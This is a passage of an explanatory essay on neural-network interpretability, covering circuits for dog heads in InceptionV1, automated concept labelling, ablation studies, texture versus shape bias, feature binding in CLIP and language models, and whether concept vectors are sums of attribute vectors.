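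InceptionV1 detects dog heads with two mirrored pathways over three layers, one for heads that face left and one for heads that face right. The pathways inhibit each other at each step. Later units take input from both, so they respond to a head in either orientation. This is more structured than the simplest method, which would be to look for eyes, fur and a snout close together in any arrangement.

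Fur looks much the same from both sides, so the evidence at one position might be 1.0 for a left-facing head and 0.6 for a right-facing one. If inhibition makes each pathway subtract the other's evidence, the left pathway outputs max(0, 1.0 − 0.6) = 0.4 and the right one outputs max(0, 0.6 − 1.0) = 0. A head unit that adds these together outputs 0.4, all of it from the left pathway. If the evidence were 0.8 for each orientation, both pathways would output 0, and so would the head unit. The real weights needn't cancel so exactly, but Olah and colleagues note that the circuit behaves partly like an exclusive OR.

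Position matters throughout the circuit. Units for a head with a neck respond only when the head is on the correct side. The units that combine the two orientations respond to left-facing and right-facing heads in areas that extend from the centre in different directions, so the snouts converge on the same point. Some connections bypass the mirrored pathways and carry information about parts of the head more directly to the later units.

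The car unit is simpler. It is in mixed4c, a layer somewhat past the middle of the network, and responds to car windows at the top of its input area and wheels at the bottom. The next layer has no equally pure car unit, because the network there puts the car feature into superposition with its dog detectors. Tracing the inputs of one of those dog units backwards would therefore reveal wheels and car windows as well as parts of dogs.

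### The evidence for the dog-head circuit

Olah and colleagues relied mainly on the weights between units, the photographs that activated each unit most, and feature visualisation, in which a computer adjusts an image until a chosen unit responds strongly. For the dog-head unit, feature visualisation produced an image with impossible geometry that still made clear what the unit responded to, and the photographs supported the same interpretation.

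Feature visualisation intervenes on an image to raise a unit's activation, so it can't show which earlier units carry the effect. The weights partly show this, but how much a snout unit raises the head unit's activation in a real photograph also depends on how active the snout unit is and on what the many smaller weights add. Olah and colleagues also simplify the weights slightly by multiplying two successive steps together and leaving out a ReLU between them.

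For the network's curve detectors, they set all the weights by hand, following their account of how the circuit worked, and got units that behaved much like the originals. They didn't do this for dog heads, but planned to test their explanation in a future article by editing the weights. They argued that this was the proper test, because someone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what will change when its weights do. In 2020, the dog-head circuit was therefore a detailed and plausible hypothesis that had not yet been tested this way.

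Olah and colleagues also proposed that similar features and circuits form in different networks, but they called their evidence anecdotal. They had seen curve detectors, and detectors for boundaries between fine and coarse patterns, in four architectures (AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and ResNetV2-50). These are low-level features, and the essay doesn't show the mirrored dog-head pathways in a second network. They also warned against inferring too much from correlations between networks. A detector for fur texture and a detector for dogs' bodies could respond to nearly the same photographs, although the first is a candidate for FLUFFY and the second is much closer to DOG.

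### Matching units to labelled concepts

Tracing circuits by hand is slow, so other researchers have automated parts of the work. In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) automated the first step, which is to work out what each unit detects. They assembled images labelled with concepts, including objects, parts, materials, textures and colours, most of which people had marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, they took the highest 0.5 per cent of its activations and compared where these occurred with the areas marked for each of 1,197 concepts.

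Their score is the intersection over union, or IoU, which divides the area where the unit is active and the concept is present by the area where either is true. If a unit is active over 300 pixels, a dog covers 500, and they overlap on 200, the IoU is 200/(300 + 500 − 200), or about 0.33. Bau and colleagues added up the areas over the whole set of images and called a unit a detector for its best-matching concept if the score exceeded 0.04. This threshold is lenient, but they found that changing it altered the number of detectors without changing how the networks ranked.

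In AlexNet, an early convolutional network, colours and textures dominated the first two layers, and more detectors for objects and parts appeared in the fifth. Human raters accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels in the first layer and 71 per cent in the fifth, compared with 82 and 91 per cent of labels written by other people. We would expect this progression if the network built objects out of simpler features, but the method doesn't examine connections between units. A texture unit in the second layer may have no influence on a dog unit in the fifth. Units in the same layer of AlexNet also don't feed one another, so a part detector in the fifth layer can't be an input to an object detector in that layer.

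Bau and colleagues also tested whether single units are easier to interpret than random directions. They replaced the 256 units in AlexNet's fifth layer with 256 random directions at right angles to one another. This rotation preserves all the information in the layer, and later weights could compensate for it exactly, but the number of distinct concepts with a matching detector fell by 80 per cent. The experiment doesn't rule out that some carefully chosen directions would be easier to interpret than single units.

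One label is often too crude for a unit that combines several concepts. Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, searched instead for logical formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. They studied the 512 units in the final convolutional layer of ResNet-18, a network trained to recognise scenes. The search starts with single concepts and repeatedly extends the ten best formulas by one concept. The single-label method had labelled one unit a bullring detector, but the unit responded to sports fields in general, except football fields. Another unit matched "(water OR river) AND NOT blue".

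The average IoU rose from 0.059 with one concept to 0.099 with up to ten. The average remained low, and some improvement was almost inevitable because longer formulas give the search many more chances to find a match. Mu and Andreas then inspected 128 units by hand and judged that 69 per cent had learnt a meaningful combination, while 31 per cent responded to at least some unrelated things. The formulas didn't always describe the combination well. One unit matched "cradle OR bus OR fire escape" because it detected vertical rails, for which the data had no label.

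A formula describes when a unit is active, not what the network used to activate it. If a unit fitted "snout AND fur", its inputs might come from a snout unit and a fur unit, or from dozens of units that match neither concept. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, point out that the formulas cover only the highest activations, and extend the method to other ranges. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) adds that the usual search may miss the best formula because it doesn't check every possibility, which would take about 2.8 × 10¹⁴ operations in the original setting. *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025) uses other models to mark the concepts in the images, to reduce the dependence on human labels.

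Mu and Andreas tested some of their formulas by changing photographs. The unit for water that isn't blue contributes strongly to the scene category "swimming hole", and when they coloured the water blue, the network's prediction changed to "grotto". Three other networks trained on the same scenes often made the same mistake. Pasting an igloo into a corridor changed the prediction to "clean room" in ResNet-18 but not in the other networks, which suggests a quirk of that one model. As with feature visualisation, these interventions change the input rather than the units directly. Recolouring the water may affect many units besides the one with the matching formula, and Mu and Andreas warn that their explanations can't establish a definite causal chain.

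### Tracing concepts from layer to layer

To find out what a dog unit is built from, researchers have to measure the connections between units as well as label the units. Kowal, Wildes and Derpanis (2024) did this in *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, using directions instead of single units. They took photographs of one category, such as tow trucks, and divided them into regions that produced similar activity in a given layer. They then passed each region through the network with everything around it blacked out, and grouped the resulting activation vectors. The centre of each group became a concept, which people could interpret by looking at the group's regions.

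In the network VGG16, a concept that looked like a wheel on a road took input from a concept for wheels and another for asphalt. In GoogLeNet, bird concepts for the category "jay" drew on concepts for bird parts, but also on concepts for tree branches and background.

Kowal and colleagues used gradients to calculate the strength of each connection. For each region that shows a wheel on a road, they calculated whether moving the earlier layer's activations very slightly in the direction of WHEEL would bring the later layer's activations closer to WHEEL ON A ROAD. The connection's strength is the fraction of regions where it would, so 40 regions out of 50 gives a strength of 0.8. This measures how consistently WHEEL helps but not how much, so a tiny effect in all 50 regions would score higher than a large effect in 40.

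Their comparison covered five main networks, three convolutional and two transformers. In the three networks they analysed layer by layer, the number of concepts per category peaked at around 20 about a third of the way through and fell to about two by the end. These two typically corresponded to the object and its background, and both contributed to the answer. If the same is true of the DOG category, backgrounds such as lawns and sofas would also help to activate it.

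Kwon, Lee and Choi (2025) return to single units in *Granular Concept Circuits*. They start with units that respond unusually strongly to a photograph, follow connections forwards through the layers, and keep only the connections that pass two tests.

The first test uses a measure called the Neuron Sensitivity Score. It sets the activation of one source unit to zero and measures how much the activation of each unit in the next layer drops. Suppose setting a fur unit to zero lowers a dog-head unit by 0.6, a bear unit by 0.3 and a rug unit by 0.1, and raises a car unit by 0.2. The method counts the car unit's rise as zero and divides each drop by the total, 1.0, so the scores are 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0. It then keeps the connections whose scores are exceptionally high.

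This is very close to the experiment needed to test the causal claim, since it removes a possible part and measures the response of a possible whole. But the division discards the size of the effect, so the scores would be the same if all the drops were a tenth as large. Changing negative values to zero also removes inhibition, so the method would miss the negative connections between the two dog-head pathways in InceptionV1. And because it silences one unit at a time, it can miss parts that substitute for each other. If either fur or a snout is enough to activate a unit fully, silencing the input for just one of them won't change the unit's response to a photograph that shows both. Kwon and colleagues describe their score as a first approximation, because there are too many possible combinations to test.

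The second test, the Semantic Flow Score, measures how much two units respond to the same images. The score is the fraction of the source unit's top images, those that activate it most, that are also among the target unit's top images. If the fur unit and the dog-head unit share four of their top ten images, the score is 0.4. Kwon and colleagues keep a connection only if its score is at least average for the layer, to exclude strong connections between units that seem unrelated.

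However, the second test can exclude real parts. A fur unit may respond most strongly to bears and sheepskin rugs. Its top images would then include few dogs, and the method could drop its connection to the dog-head unit no matter how much the dog-head unit depended on it. Two units that detect increasingly specific versions of the same thing will pass more easily. One published circuit, for a photograph of a peacock, runs from broad blue tones to blue scales and textured surfaces, and then to blue patterns on decorative objects. This narrowing of a concept resembles Stecher's differentiation more than the assembly of a whole from unlike parts.

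### What happens when researchers remove the units

To test their concepts, Kowal and colleagues chose one at random at each of four layers and subtracted its direction from the activations in increasing amounts. In every model, accuracy averaged over 50 ImageNet categories fell faster than when they subtracted random directions. They rescaled the amount of suppression separately for each network, so the curves can't be used to compare the size of the effect across models. Random directions are also a fairly weak control, because they may contain little of the layer's normal activity. Suppressing a concept from an unrelated category would have been a stricter control.

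For 100 randomly selected ImageNet photographs, Kwon and colleagues set all the units in the circuits they had found to zero and recorded the logit, the score a network assigns to a category before it converts its scores into probabilities. They compared this with setting the same number of units to zero, chosen either at random or from outside the circuits.

| Network | Intact | Circuits removed | Random units removed | Units outside the circuits removed |
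|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 17.17 | 6.41 | 15.66 | 16.12 |
| ResNet101 | 17.46 | 6.18 | 13.80 | 14.58 |
| VGG19 | 20.94 | 12.93 | 19.03 | 19.93 |
| MobileNetV3 | 17.34 | 12.95 | 15.01 | 15.88 |

Removing the circuits from ResNet50 lowered its score by 10.76, about seven times as much as removing random units. In MobileNetV3, the drop was 4.39, less than twice the drop for random units. The circuits affect both networks' answers, but to different degrees.

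The controls remove the same number of units as the circuits, but those units may be less active. Each circuit starts from a unit whose response to the photograph is in its top 1 per cent, whereas many randomly chosen units will be nearly inactive, and setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing. Some of the difference in the table may therefore come from removing more activity rather than from removing the right concepts. Removing equally active units from outside the circuits would show whether it does.

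Another difficulty is that the experiment removes all the circuits for a photograph at once. These can include units for the whole object as well as its parts and background, so a large drop in the score could fit many accounts of how the parts contribute. If the circuits for a photograph of a dog include a dog-head unit, the score for the breed could fall because that unit is off, even if the fur and snout units never influenced it.

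One of their examples involves a dog. ResNet50 had misclassified a photograph of a schipperke, a small black breed, as a football. Silencing a circuit whose images resembled footballs or doubling the activity of circuits with schipperke-related images raised the score for "schipperke". This suggests that separate groups of units were pushing the answer in different directions. But it is a single photograph, and they again measured the effect on the final category.

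A direct test would silence the snout units and record the dog-head unit's activation over many photographs. A control would instead silence units that are just as active for the same photographs but detect something else, such as grass. Kwon and colleagues' first score already contains the raw measurement, the drop in a later unit's activation when an earlier unit is silenced. But they use the score to choose connections and then evaluate the finished circuits by their effect on the network's answer, so their results don't show how much a whole typically depends on a part.

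### Parts and wholes in vision transformers

Much of the recent work concerns vision transformers, which divide an image into square patches and keep an activation vector for each. Attention can pass information between any two patches, so from the first layer onwards, a patch showing a snout can receive information about the ears.

The overall order of features still resembles that of convolutional networks. For *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people annotated about 6,600 features in three models, 200 from each layer. The features came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few learned vectors. Colours and lines were common in early layers, and objects in later ones. As with Network Dissection, this ordering does not show whether particular early features produce particular later ones.

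In *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026) traced such connections in the vision models CLIP and DINO to study how they recognise abstract concepts in icons, such as "angry" in a picture of a red face with flames. They replaced parts of each network with transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to imitate a feed-forward layer. They then calculated each connection's strength by multiplying the earlier feature's activation by its gradient effect on the later one. Features for colours and simple shapes dominated the early layers, and features for objects such as fire and faces came before those for the abstract concept. When an icon contained the word for the concept, the models used a different route through features for text.

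Ding and colleagues report that intervening on the intermediate features confirmed their role in recognising the abstract concepts, which is better evidence than the order of layers. But they named the features by their correlations with labels that a language model had assigned to the icons, and they could call a feature "fire" for an icon only if that icon's labels included fire. They also deliberately left out concrete concepts such as "dog". Fire is a conventional sign of anger, not a part of it, so a circuit from FIRE to ANGRY shows that one concept can help activate another, but not that the second contains the first.

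Żukowska, Stammer and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Through Circuits*, used a stricter intervention to find the connections that a transformer needs for a whole category. They take a photograph of a zebra, for example, and use an image generator to replace the animal with plausible background. They then run the network on the original photograph, but replace the signal on one connection with the signal it carries for the edited photograph. If the score for "zebra" hardly changes, they leave that connection out of the circuit. The remaining connections should be enough to recognise zebras even when every other connection carries its signal from the edited photograph.

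Using the painted-over photograph has an advantage over setting units to zero, which can put a network into a state that no real image would produce. The test also complements Kwon and colleagues', because it shows whether the circuit is sufficient, whereas removing a circuit shows whether it is necessary. Żukowska and colleagues report circuits up to ten times sparser than those from earlier methods. They also corrected errors by switching off particular circuits, including errors CLIP made by relying on misleading text in an image instead of the object.

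But their circuits don't identify parts. The nodes are attention heads and feed-forward blocks, which may each handle many features, and painting over the entire animal removes its stripes, legs and head together. The same procedure could address the question about parts if the second photograph lacked only the snout and the researchers measured a dog feature inside the network as well as the final answer.

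Even then, they would need to be careful about what counts as the snout inside the network. *Metonymy in vision models undermines attention-based interpretability* (2026) found that in modern pretrained vision transformers, the representation of one part of an object also carries a good deal of information about the rest of it. The activation vector at the snout may therefore also reflect the ears, the fur and perhaps the fact that the animal is a dog. If a researcher set that vector to zero and the response to DOG fell, she couldn't conclude that the network had been relying on the snout, because she might also have removed information about the rest of the dog. The study reduced this leakage by masking the input image and running the network a second time on the visible part, which roughly doubled the computation.

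## Does the network check that the parts belong to one animal?

Suppose a video clip shows a silent, long-haired cat next to a hairless dog that is barking. The earlier DOG unit with a bias of −1.5, which needs both FLUFFY and BARKS, outputs 0.5, just as it would for a single fluffy, barking dog. There is a dog in the clip, so the answer is right, but only by accident, because the cat's fur activates FLUFFY. The hairless dog alone would leave the unit off. If we replaced the dog with a radio playing recorded barking, the unit would still output 0.5.

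The unit makes this mistake because it adds the features of the whole clip before it applies the cut-off. We can write each animal as a pair of numbers, with FLUFFY first and BARKS second. The cat is (1, 0) and the dog is (0, 1), which add up to (1, 1). A fluffy, barking dog next to a hairless, silent cat gives (1, 1) + (0, 0), which is also (1, 1), so no later layer can recover the difference between the two clips. If the network applied the cut-off to each animal and then added the results, the first clip would give 0 + 0 = 0 and the second 0.5 + 0 = 0.5.

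To check this, the network has to keep track of which features belong to the same animal, which psychologists and neuroscientists call the binding problem. Position often helps. A convolutional unit combines only what falls inside its window, so it won't mix up two animals at opposite ends of a picture. But position can't help match a bark to an animal if the sound was recorded with a single microphone.

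Checking that parts are arranged correctly is different from binding them to the right animal. A picture of one dog poses no binding problem, but a network could still fail to detect that the dog's legs are growing out of its head. Experiments on image networks have mostly tested arrangement, while those on language models have tested binding.

### Recognising objects from small patches

A network can do well on ImageNet with almost no information about how the parts of an image are arranged. In *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, Brendel and Bethge (2019) altered ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, so that each unit receives input from only a small square of the image. The resulting network, BagNet, scores every square separately for each category and averages the scores, so a square's position in the image doesn't affect the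 result.

The BagNet that used squares of 33 by 33 pixels, about 2 per cent of the image's area, ranked the correct category among its top five for 87.6 per cent of photographs. With squares of 17 by 17 pixels, it did so for 80.5 per cent, which matches AlexNet. The squares that counted most were often parts of the object, such as a flamingo's beak. But the BagNets frequently identified the tench, a large fish, by fingers against a greenish background, because people hold up a tench to photograph it. Brendel and Bethge also point out that, because each square adds its evidence independently, five loose wheels would give the network stronger evidence for a bicycle than an actual bicycle would.

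BagNets show that a network can do well on ImageNet without using any arrangement of parts beyond what fits in a small square. Brendel and Bethge also tested whether several ordinary networks ignore that larger arrangement. They scrambled photographs with a method that keeps local textures but destroys the overall shape, and VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 per cent. They also hid squares of each image one at a time and then together. If hiding the snout lowers the score for "dog" by 2, hiding the tail lowers it by 3 and hiding both lowers it by 5, the network is adding the evidence from the two parts. If it needed both, hiding either one would lower the score as much as hiding both. In VGG-16, the effects of hiding parts more than about 30 pixels apart were almost additive. Deeper and more accurate networks showed more interaction between parts.

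### Texture against shape

Fur is a texture, and a network could rely on it while ignoring the animal's shape. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018) tested this in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, using 1,280 images that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, the share that matched the shape was 95.9 per cent for people, 42.9 per cent for AlexNet, 31.2 per cent for GoogLeNet, 22.1 per cent for ResNet-50 and 17.2 per cent for VGG-16.

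FLUFFY could still be a constituent of DOG, but this result casts doubt on Stecher's other example, in which DOG consists of HEAD, BODY and TAIL. Those parts can't have contributed much if a change of skin overrides them.

The preference came largely from the training images. Geirhos and colleagues repainted ImageNet in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. A ResNet-50 trained on the repainted images chose the shape 81 per cent of the time. BagNets learnt the repainted images badly, as these top-five accuracies show:

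| Network | Trained and tested on ordinary photographs | Trained and tested on repainted photographs |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 92.9% | 79.0% |
| BagNet, 33-pixel squares | 86.4% | 48.9% |
| BagNet, 17-pixel squares | 80.3% | 29.3% |
| BagNet, 9-pixel squares | 70.0% | 10.0% |

The same architecture can therefore learn to use larger structures when small ones stop being informative. With ordinary photographs, it has little reason to.

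Other researchers have since questioned what the conflict images measure. The score is relative, so it rises if a network gets better at using shape or just worse at using texture. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) rejects the original conclusion, based on tests that suppress particular features in a controlled way.

### Rearranging the parts

A more direct test is to keep the parts intact but rearrange them. In *Deep convolutional networks do not classify based on global object shape*, Baker, Lu and colleagues (2018) used displays that kept an object's local features but disrupted its overall shape. Human accuracy fell to 28 per cent, while the networks gave the same labels as before. Small changes to the contours ruined the networks' answers but not people's. In *Deep learning models fail to capture the configural nature of human shape perception*, Baker and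 Elder (2022) cut animal silhouettes in half, flipped the bottom half and rejoined the pieces. This also hurt people's performance but not the networks'. The method has weaknesses, since flipping half of a symmetrical shape changes nothing and a black silhouette hides much of an animal's structure.

Doshi, Konkle and colleagues (2025) designed a stricter test in *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models*. They used an image generator to make sets of 16 square tiles that form one object in one order and a different object in another, for example a wolf and an elephant. A model scores on a pair only if it recognises both objects. Since the tiles are identical, a model that added up evidence tile by tile would give the same answer for both arrangements and get at least one wrong. With nine categories, random guessing would succeed on 1 pair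 in 81, or about 1.2 per cent.

Scores varied widely among the 86 models tested. BagNets scored between 1.4 and 5.5 per cent, and ResNet-50 scored 16.7. A vision transformer trained on ImageNet's labels scored 23.6 per cent, whereas SigLIP, a transformer of the same size trained to match images with text, scored 77.8. The two are about equally accurate on ImageNet (76.4 and 75.0 per cent), so ImageNet accuracy is a poor guide to whether a model uses the arrangement of parts. The best models, which had learnt either from images without labels or from images paired with text, came close to human performance.

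Doshi and colleagues then looked for the source of this ability in DINOv2, a transformer trained without labels that scored 61.1 per cent. The score collapsed when they limited attention in the middle layers so that each image patch could use only patches one or two steps away. When they blocked those neighbours and allowed only distant patches, the score barely changed. In another high-scoring model, the early layers produced similar representations of the wolf and the elephant made from the same tiles. By the last layers, sharing tiles made no difference, and the representations of two wolves made from different tiles were more alike. ResNet-50 did not show this change across its layers.

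The older finding that networks ignore arrangement holds for the networks it came from but not for the best recent ones. It needs qualifying even for older networks, because the dog-head circuit in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) depends on where the parts are. Yet more than two-thirds of this network's answers followed texture rather than shape. Both can be true because a network can compute a feature that depends on arrangement and give it little weight. InceptionV1 averages each feature over the whole image before its final decision, and elephant skin that covers an entire cat provides evidence at many positions, while the cat's head provides it at only a few.

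### Captions as unordered words

None of these pictures requires the network to match features to the correct one of two objects. Researchers have studied that problem mostly in models that connect images with text, especially CLIP. CLIP has an image network and a text network, and each turns its input into a vector. Training on captioned pictures from the web adjusts both networks so that a picture's vector is closer to its own caption's vector than to those of other captions.

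In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) gave vision-language models a photograph and two captions that differed only in which object had which attribute, such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". CLIP chose the correct caption in 62 per cent of 28,748 cases, when guessing would give 50. Two other models, BLIP and X-VLM, reached 88 and 87 per cent, so not all vision-language models have this weakness. Most of the models were near or below chance on relations, such as whether the dog is behind the tree or the tree is behind the dog.

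Yuksekgonul and colleagues propose that the training task explains this. CLIP can match a photograph of a horse on grass with its caption just by detecting a horse and grass, because hardly any other caption in the batch will mention both. As evidence, they shuffled the words of every caption in two standard collections and found that most models could still match captions with pictures almost as well as before.

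They then trained CLIP further on batches that included each caption with some of its words swapped, along with very similar photographs. Accuracy on relations rose from 63 to 81 per cent, but accuracy on attributes rose only from 62 to 71. Some of the gain may not reflect binding, because a model can reject "the grass is eating the horse" from the text alone. A fairer test would use a scene with a brown dog and a white cat, because the caption is just as plausible with the colours swapped.

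A poor match between picture and caption could also have another cause. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) reports that the image vector and the text vector each contain information about which attribute goes with which object, but that the two aren't aligned. To illustrate, let the first entry of each vector record that a dog, a cat, brown and white are all present:

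| | Brown dog, white cat | White dog, brown cat |
|---|---|---|
| Image vector | (1, 1, 0) | (1, −1, 0) |
| Caption vector | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |

Every image has a dot product of 1 with every caption, so this can't be used to pick the right caption, although each vector on its own is enough to distinguish the two scenes. Swapping the second and third entries of each caption vector changes the dot product to 2 for a correct match and 0 for an incorrect one. The repair in the 2025 paper is also a linear transformation of the text vectors, and it leaves the rest of CLIP unchanged.

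*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (2026) cautions that analyses of binding in CLIP depend mainly on linear probes, simple classifiers trained to read information out of a vector. When a probe fails, the vector may still contain the information in a more complicated form.

### Binding vectors in language models

Language models can keep such pairs apart, and researchers know a good deal about how some of them do it. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, used short texts saying, for example, that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, followed by a question about where one of them lives. The pairings change from text to text, so the model can't have stored them in its weights and must hold them in its activations.

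Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model labels each pair with what they call a binding ID. It adds one label to the vectors for "Alice" and "France" and another to those for "Bob" and "Thailand". When a question mentions Bob, the model retrieves the country whose label matches his. If *e* is a name, *a* is a country and *k* is the number of the pair, the vectors are

name: *f*(*e*) + *b*(*k*), and country: *g*(*a*) + *c*(*k*),

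where *f* and *g* give the content and *b* and *c* give the label. (The labels for names and countries are different vectors, but they come in matching pairs.)

To test this, they needed to change the labels without changing the content. In each of 500 samples, they subtracted the activations at the first country from those at the second, then averaged the results. Averaging cancels out the particular countries and leaves *c*(1) − *c*(0), the difference between the two labels. Adding this difference to the vector for "France" and subtracting it from the vector for "Thailand" should swap their labels, so the model should then answer that Alice lives in Bangkok. The table gives the accuracy of LLaMA-30b, measured against the original text.

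| Labels changed | Question about first person | Question about second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Countries | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Names | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Both, using random vectors of the same length | 0.97 | 1.00 |

Accuracy near zero means the model consistently gave the other person's city. If the change had only confused the model, it would still have been right about half the time. Swapping the labels on both names and countries at once restored the original matches. Random vectors had no effect, even when applied to the countries or the names alone.

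A further experiment showed that the model was not simply using the distance between words. When Feng and Steinhardt altered the position information so that the two names in effect swapped places, the answers hardly changed. Labels from one topic also worked on another. In texts with three pairs, where chance is 0.33, labels taken from texts about coloured shapes gave an accuracy of 0.71 on questions about capitals, compared with 0.88 for labels from the capitals texts themselves. All the sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA models they tested used binding IDs, although the model used a different method for one question-answering format.

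In "The cat is fluffy. The dog barks", a model of this kind would give CAT and FLUFFY one label and DOG and BARKS another. This works only because a transformer keeps a separate vector for each token. If it added the four vectors, the sum would contain the same words and labels whichever animal barked. In their brain-imaging study *Distributed neural encoding of binding to thematic roles*, Lalisse and Smolensky (2021) similarly note that the sum of the word patterns is the same whether a cat chased a dog or a dog chased a cat, unless the pattern for "cat" depends on its role.

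*Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) describes three ways in which a language model retrieves the other member of a pair, so matching labels is only part of the explanation. Given "The cat is fluffy. The dog is smooth" and the question of which animal is smooth, a positional mechanism identifies "smooth" as part of the second pair and returns that pair's animal. A lexical mechanism returns the animal from whichever pair contains the word "smooth". A reflexive mechanism uses a pointer to the word "dog" itself, and it fails if a researcher transplants that pointer into a text that doesn't mention a dog. All three normally lead to the same answer, so a correct answer doesn't show which one produced it. Earlier work had attributed retrieval mainly to the positional mechanism.

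### Binding in models that combine images and text

Vision-language models that answer questions about pictures seem to use a similar method, based on positions in the image instead of the text. Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, found that these models label objects by location, regardless of what the objects are. A red square and a blue circle would get the same two labels as a blue square and a red circle in the same positions. The models still make binding errors, which the paper traces directly to failures of the labelling mechanism.

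In *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, Haputhanthri and Campbell (2026) reduced the load on this mechanism by training a model to deal with one object at a time. The model points to each object by writing out its coordinates, much as people are thought to attend to objects in turn. Further training of this kind eliminated the binding errors on new tasks, which they consider a proof of principle. The result also suggests that the models could already represent the features of each object, and made errors when several objects competed at once.

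A label based on location would keep the cat's fur separate from the dog's bare skin. To assign the barking to the dog, a model would also need to link the sound to a place in the picture, for instance through the movement of the dog's mouth. That is harder than any of the problems in these experiments.

### Which failures count against assembly

A network that makes the mistake about the cat and the hairless dog is still assembling DOG from simpler features. The cat's fur can push DOG over its threshold only if FLUFFY contributes to DOG, so the network has combined the two features without checking where they came from. BagNets also combine evidence from many squares. But these cases are evidence against assembly in the stronger sense of Stecher's definition, which requires the new representation to include how its constituents are related. A sum of features omits that information, even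 when the resulting labels are accurate.

CLIP's errors have even less bearing on how DOG is formed. They are errors in attaching BROWN to an already formed DOG, and the alignment result suggests that some of them arise only when CLIP compares the picture with the caption.

A network that needed only one cue would be a more serious problem for the idea that networks assemble DOG from simpler representations. If a single patch of fur made the network answer "dog", and nothing else in the photograph affected the answer, DOG would have only one constituent, the fur detector, although that detector might itself combine colours and edges. The texture experiments give some support for this in ResNet-50, but about a fifth of its answers still followed the shape, and far more did after different training.

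SigLIP must be using the arrangement of the tiles to succeed on the anagrams, but this doesn't prove that it assembles objects from parts. It could recognise a wolf by its overall outline, without separate features for the head and legs. Doshi and colleagues note that their test concerns whole objects and doesn't directly examine how models compose them from parts.

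## Is the DOG vector a sum of vectors for its attributes?

If a network has separate features for fur and barking, the simplest way for DOG to contain them is for its vector to be the sum of the vectors for ANIMAL, FLUFFY and BARKS. This version of the containment claim is easier to test than most because it implies a way to recover each part from the DOG vector.

Suppose the three directions are at right angles and have length 1, with ANIMAL = (1, 0, 0), FLUFFY = (0, 1, 0) and BARKS = (0, 0, 1). Not all dogs are very fluffy, so FLUFFY gets a weight of 0.5:

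DOG = ANIMAL + 0.5 × FLUFFY + BARKS = (1, 0.5, 1).

The dot product of DOG with FLUFFY is 0.5, and with each of the other two directions it is 1. Each dot product equals the weight of that direction in the sum, because the other terms contribute nothing.

If FLUFFY's direction changes to (0.6, 0.8, 0), it still has length 1 but now overlaps with ANIMAL. DOG becomes (1.3, 0.4, 1), and its dot product with FLUFFY rises from 0.5 to 1.1. The extra 0.6 comes from ANIMAL. A frog with the vector (1, 0, 0) would therefore score 0.6 for fluffiness, which is more than FLUFFY's weight of 0.5 in DOG.

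Someone who knew all three directions could correct this error. The vector (0, 1.25, 0) has a dot product of 1 with FLUFFY and 0 with ANIMAL and BARKS, so it returns 0.5 for the dog and 0 for the frog. The correction makes the reading more sensitive to noise because it multiplies any random error in the second entry by 1.25. It also isn't always possible in superposition.

### A sum that can fail

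Writing DOG as a sum of attribute vectors proves very little. In three dimensions, any vector is a weighted sum of any three independent vectors, so a DOG vector of (1, 0.5, 1) could also be a weighted sum of independent vectors for unrelated concepts, such as TEAPOT, TUESDAY and PURPLE. The claim that DOG is a sum of its attributes becomes testable only if the same FLUFFY vector has to be used in the sums for several animals.

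Trager, Perera and colleagues (2023), in *Linear Spaces of Meanings*, define such a test for combinations of factors, such as a coat and an animal. They call a set of vectors decomposable if each value of each factor can have its own vector, and the vector for every combination is the sum of the vectors for its values. Equivalently, changing the coat has to shift the vector by the same amount whatever the animal:

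*u*(fluffy, dog) − *u*(smooth, dog) = *u*(fluffy, cat) − *u*(smooth, cat).

Vectors from a trained network will rarely satisfy this exactly, so a researcher needs to measure how far they are from doing so. Trager and colleagues show that simple averages give the closest additive approximation. The vector for FLUFFY, for example, is the average of all the fluffy combinations minus the average of everything. They call the results "ideal words". If *u*(*z*) is the real vector for combination *z* and *û*(*z*) is the sum of its ideal words and the overall average, the error is the mean of

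‖*u*(*z*) − *û*(*z*)‖²

over all combinations. (They credit Jacob Andreas with an earlier framework, from 2019, that also searches for primitive vectors but has to find them by solving an optimisation problem.)

Suppose a network produces these vectors:

| | Cat | Dog |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth | (0, 0) | (0, 2) |
| Fluffy | (2, 0) | (2, 3) |

The additive approximation is off by 0.25 in the second entry of each of the four vectors, so the error is 0.0625, or about 2 per cent of the total variation among the vectors. The error would be zero if the fluffy dog's vector were (2, 2).

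Whether 2 per cent is low depends on how much variation random vectors would leave unexplained. Once their average has been subtracted, four vectors can differ in three independent ways. The additive approximation covers two of them, so random vectors would leave only a third of the variation unexplained, on average. Larger tables are a much harder test. Trager and colleagues used one collection with 28,175 combinations and only 360 ideal words, for which random vectors would leave almost 99 per cent unexplained. Researchers can estimate the share expected by chance for real data by shuffling the vectors among the combinations.

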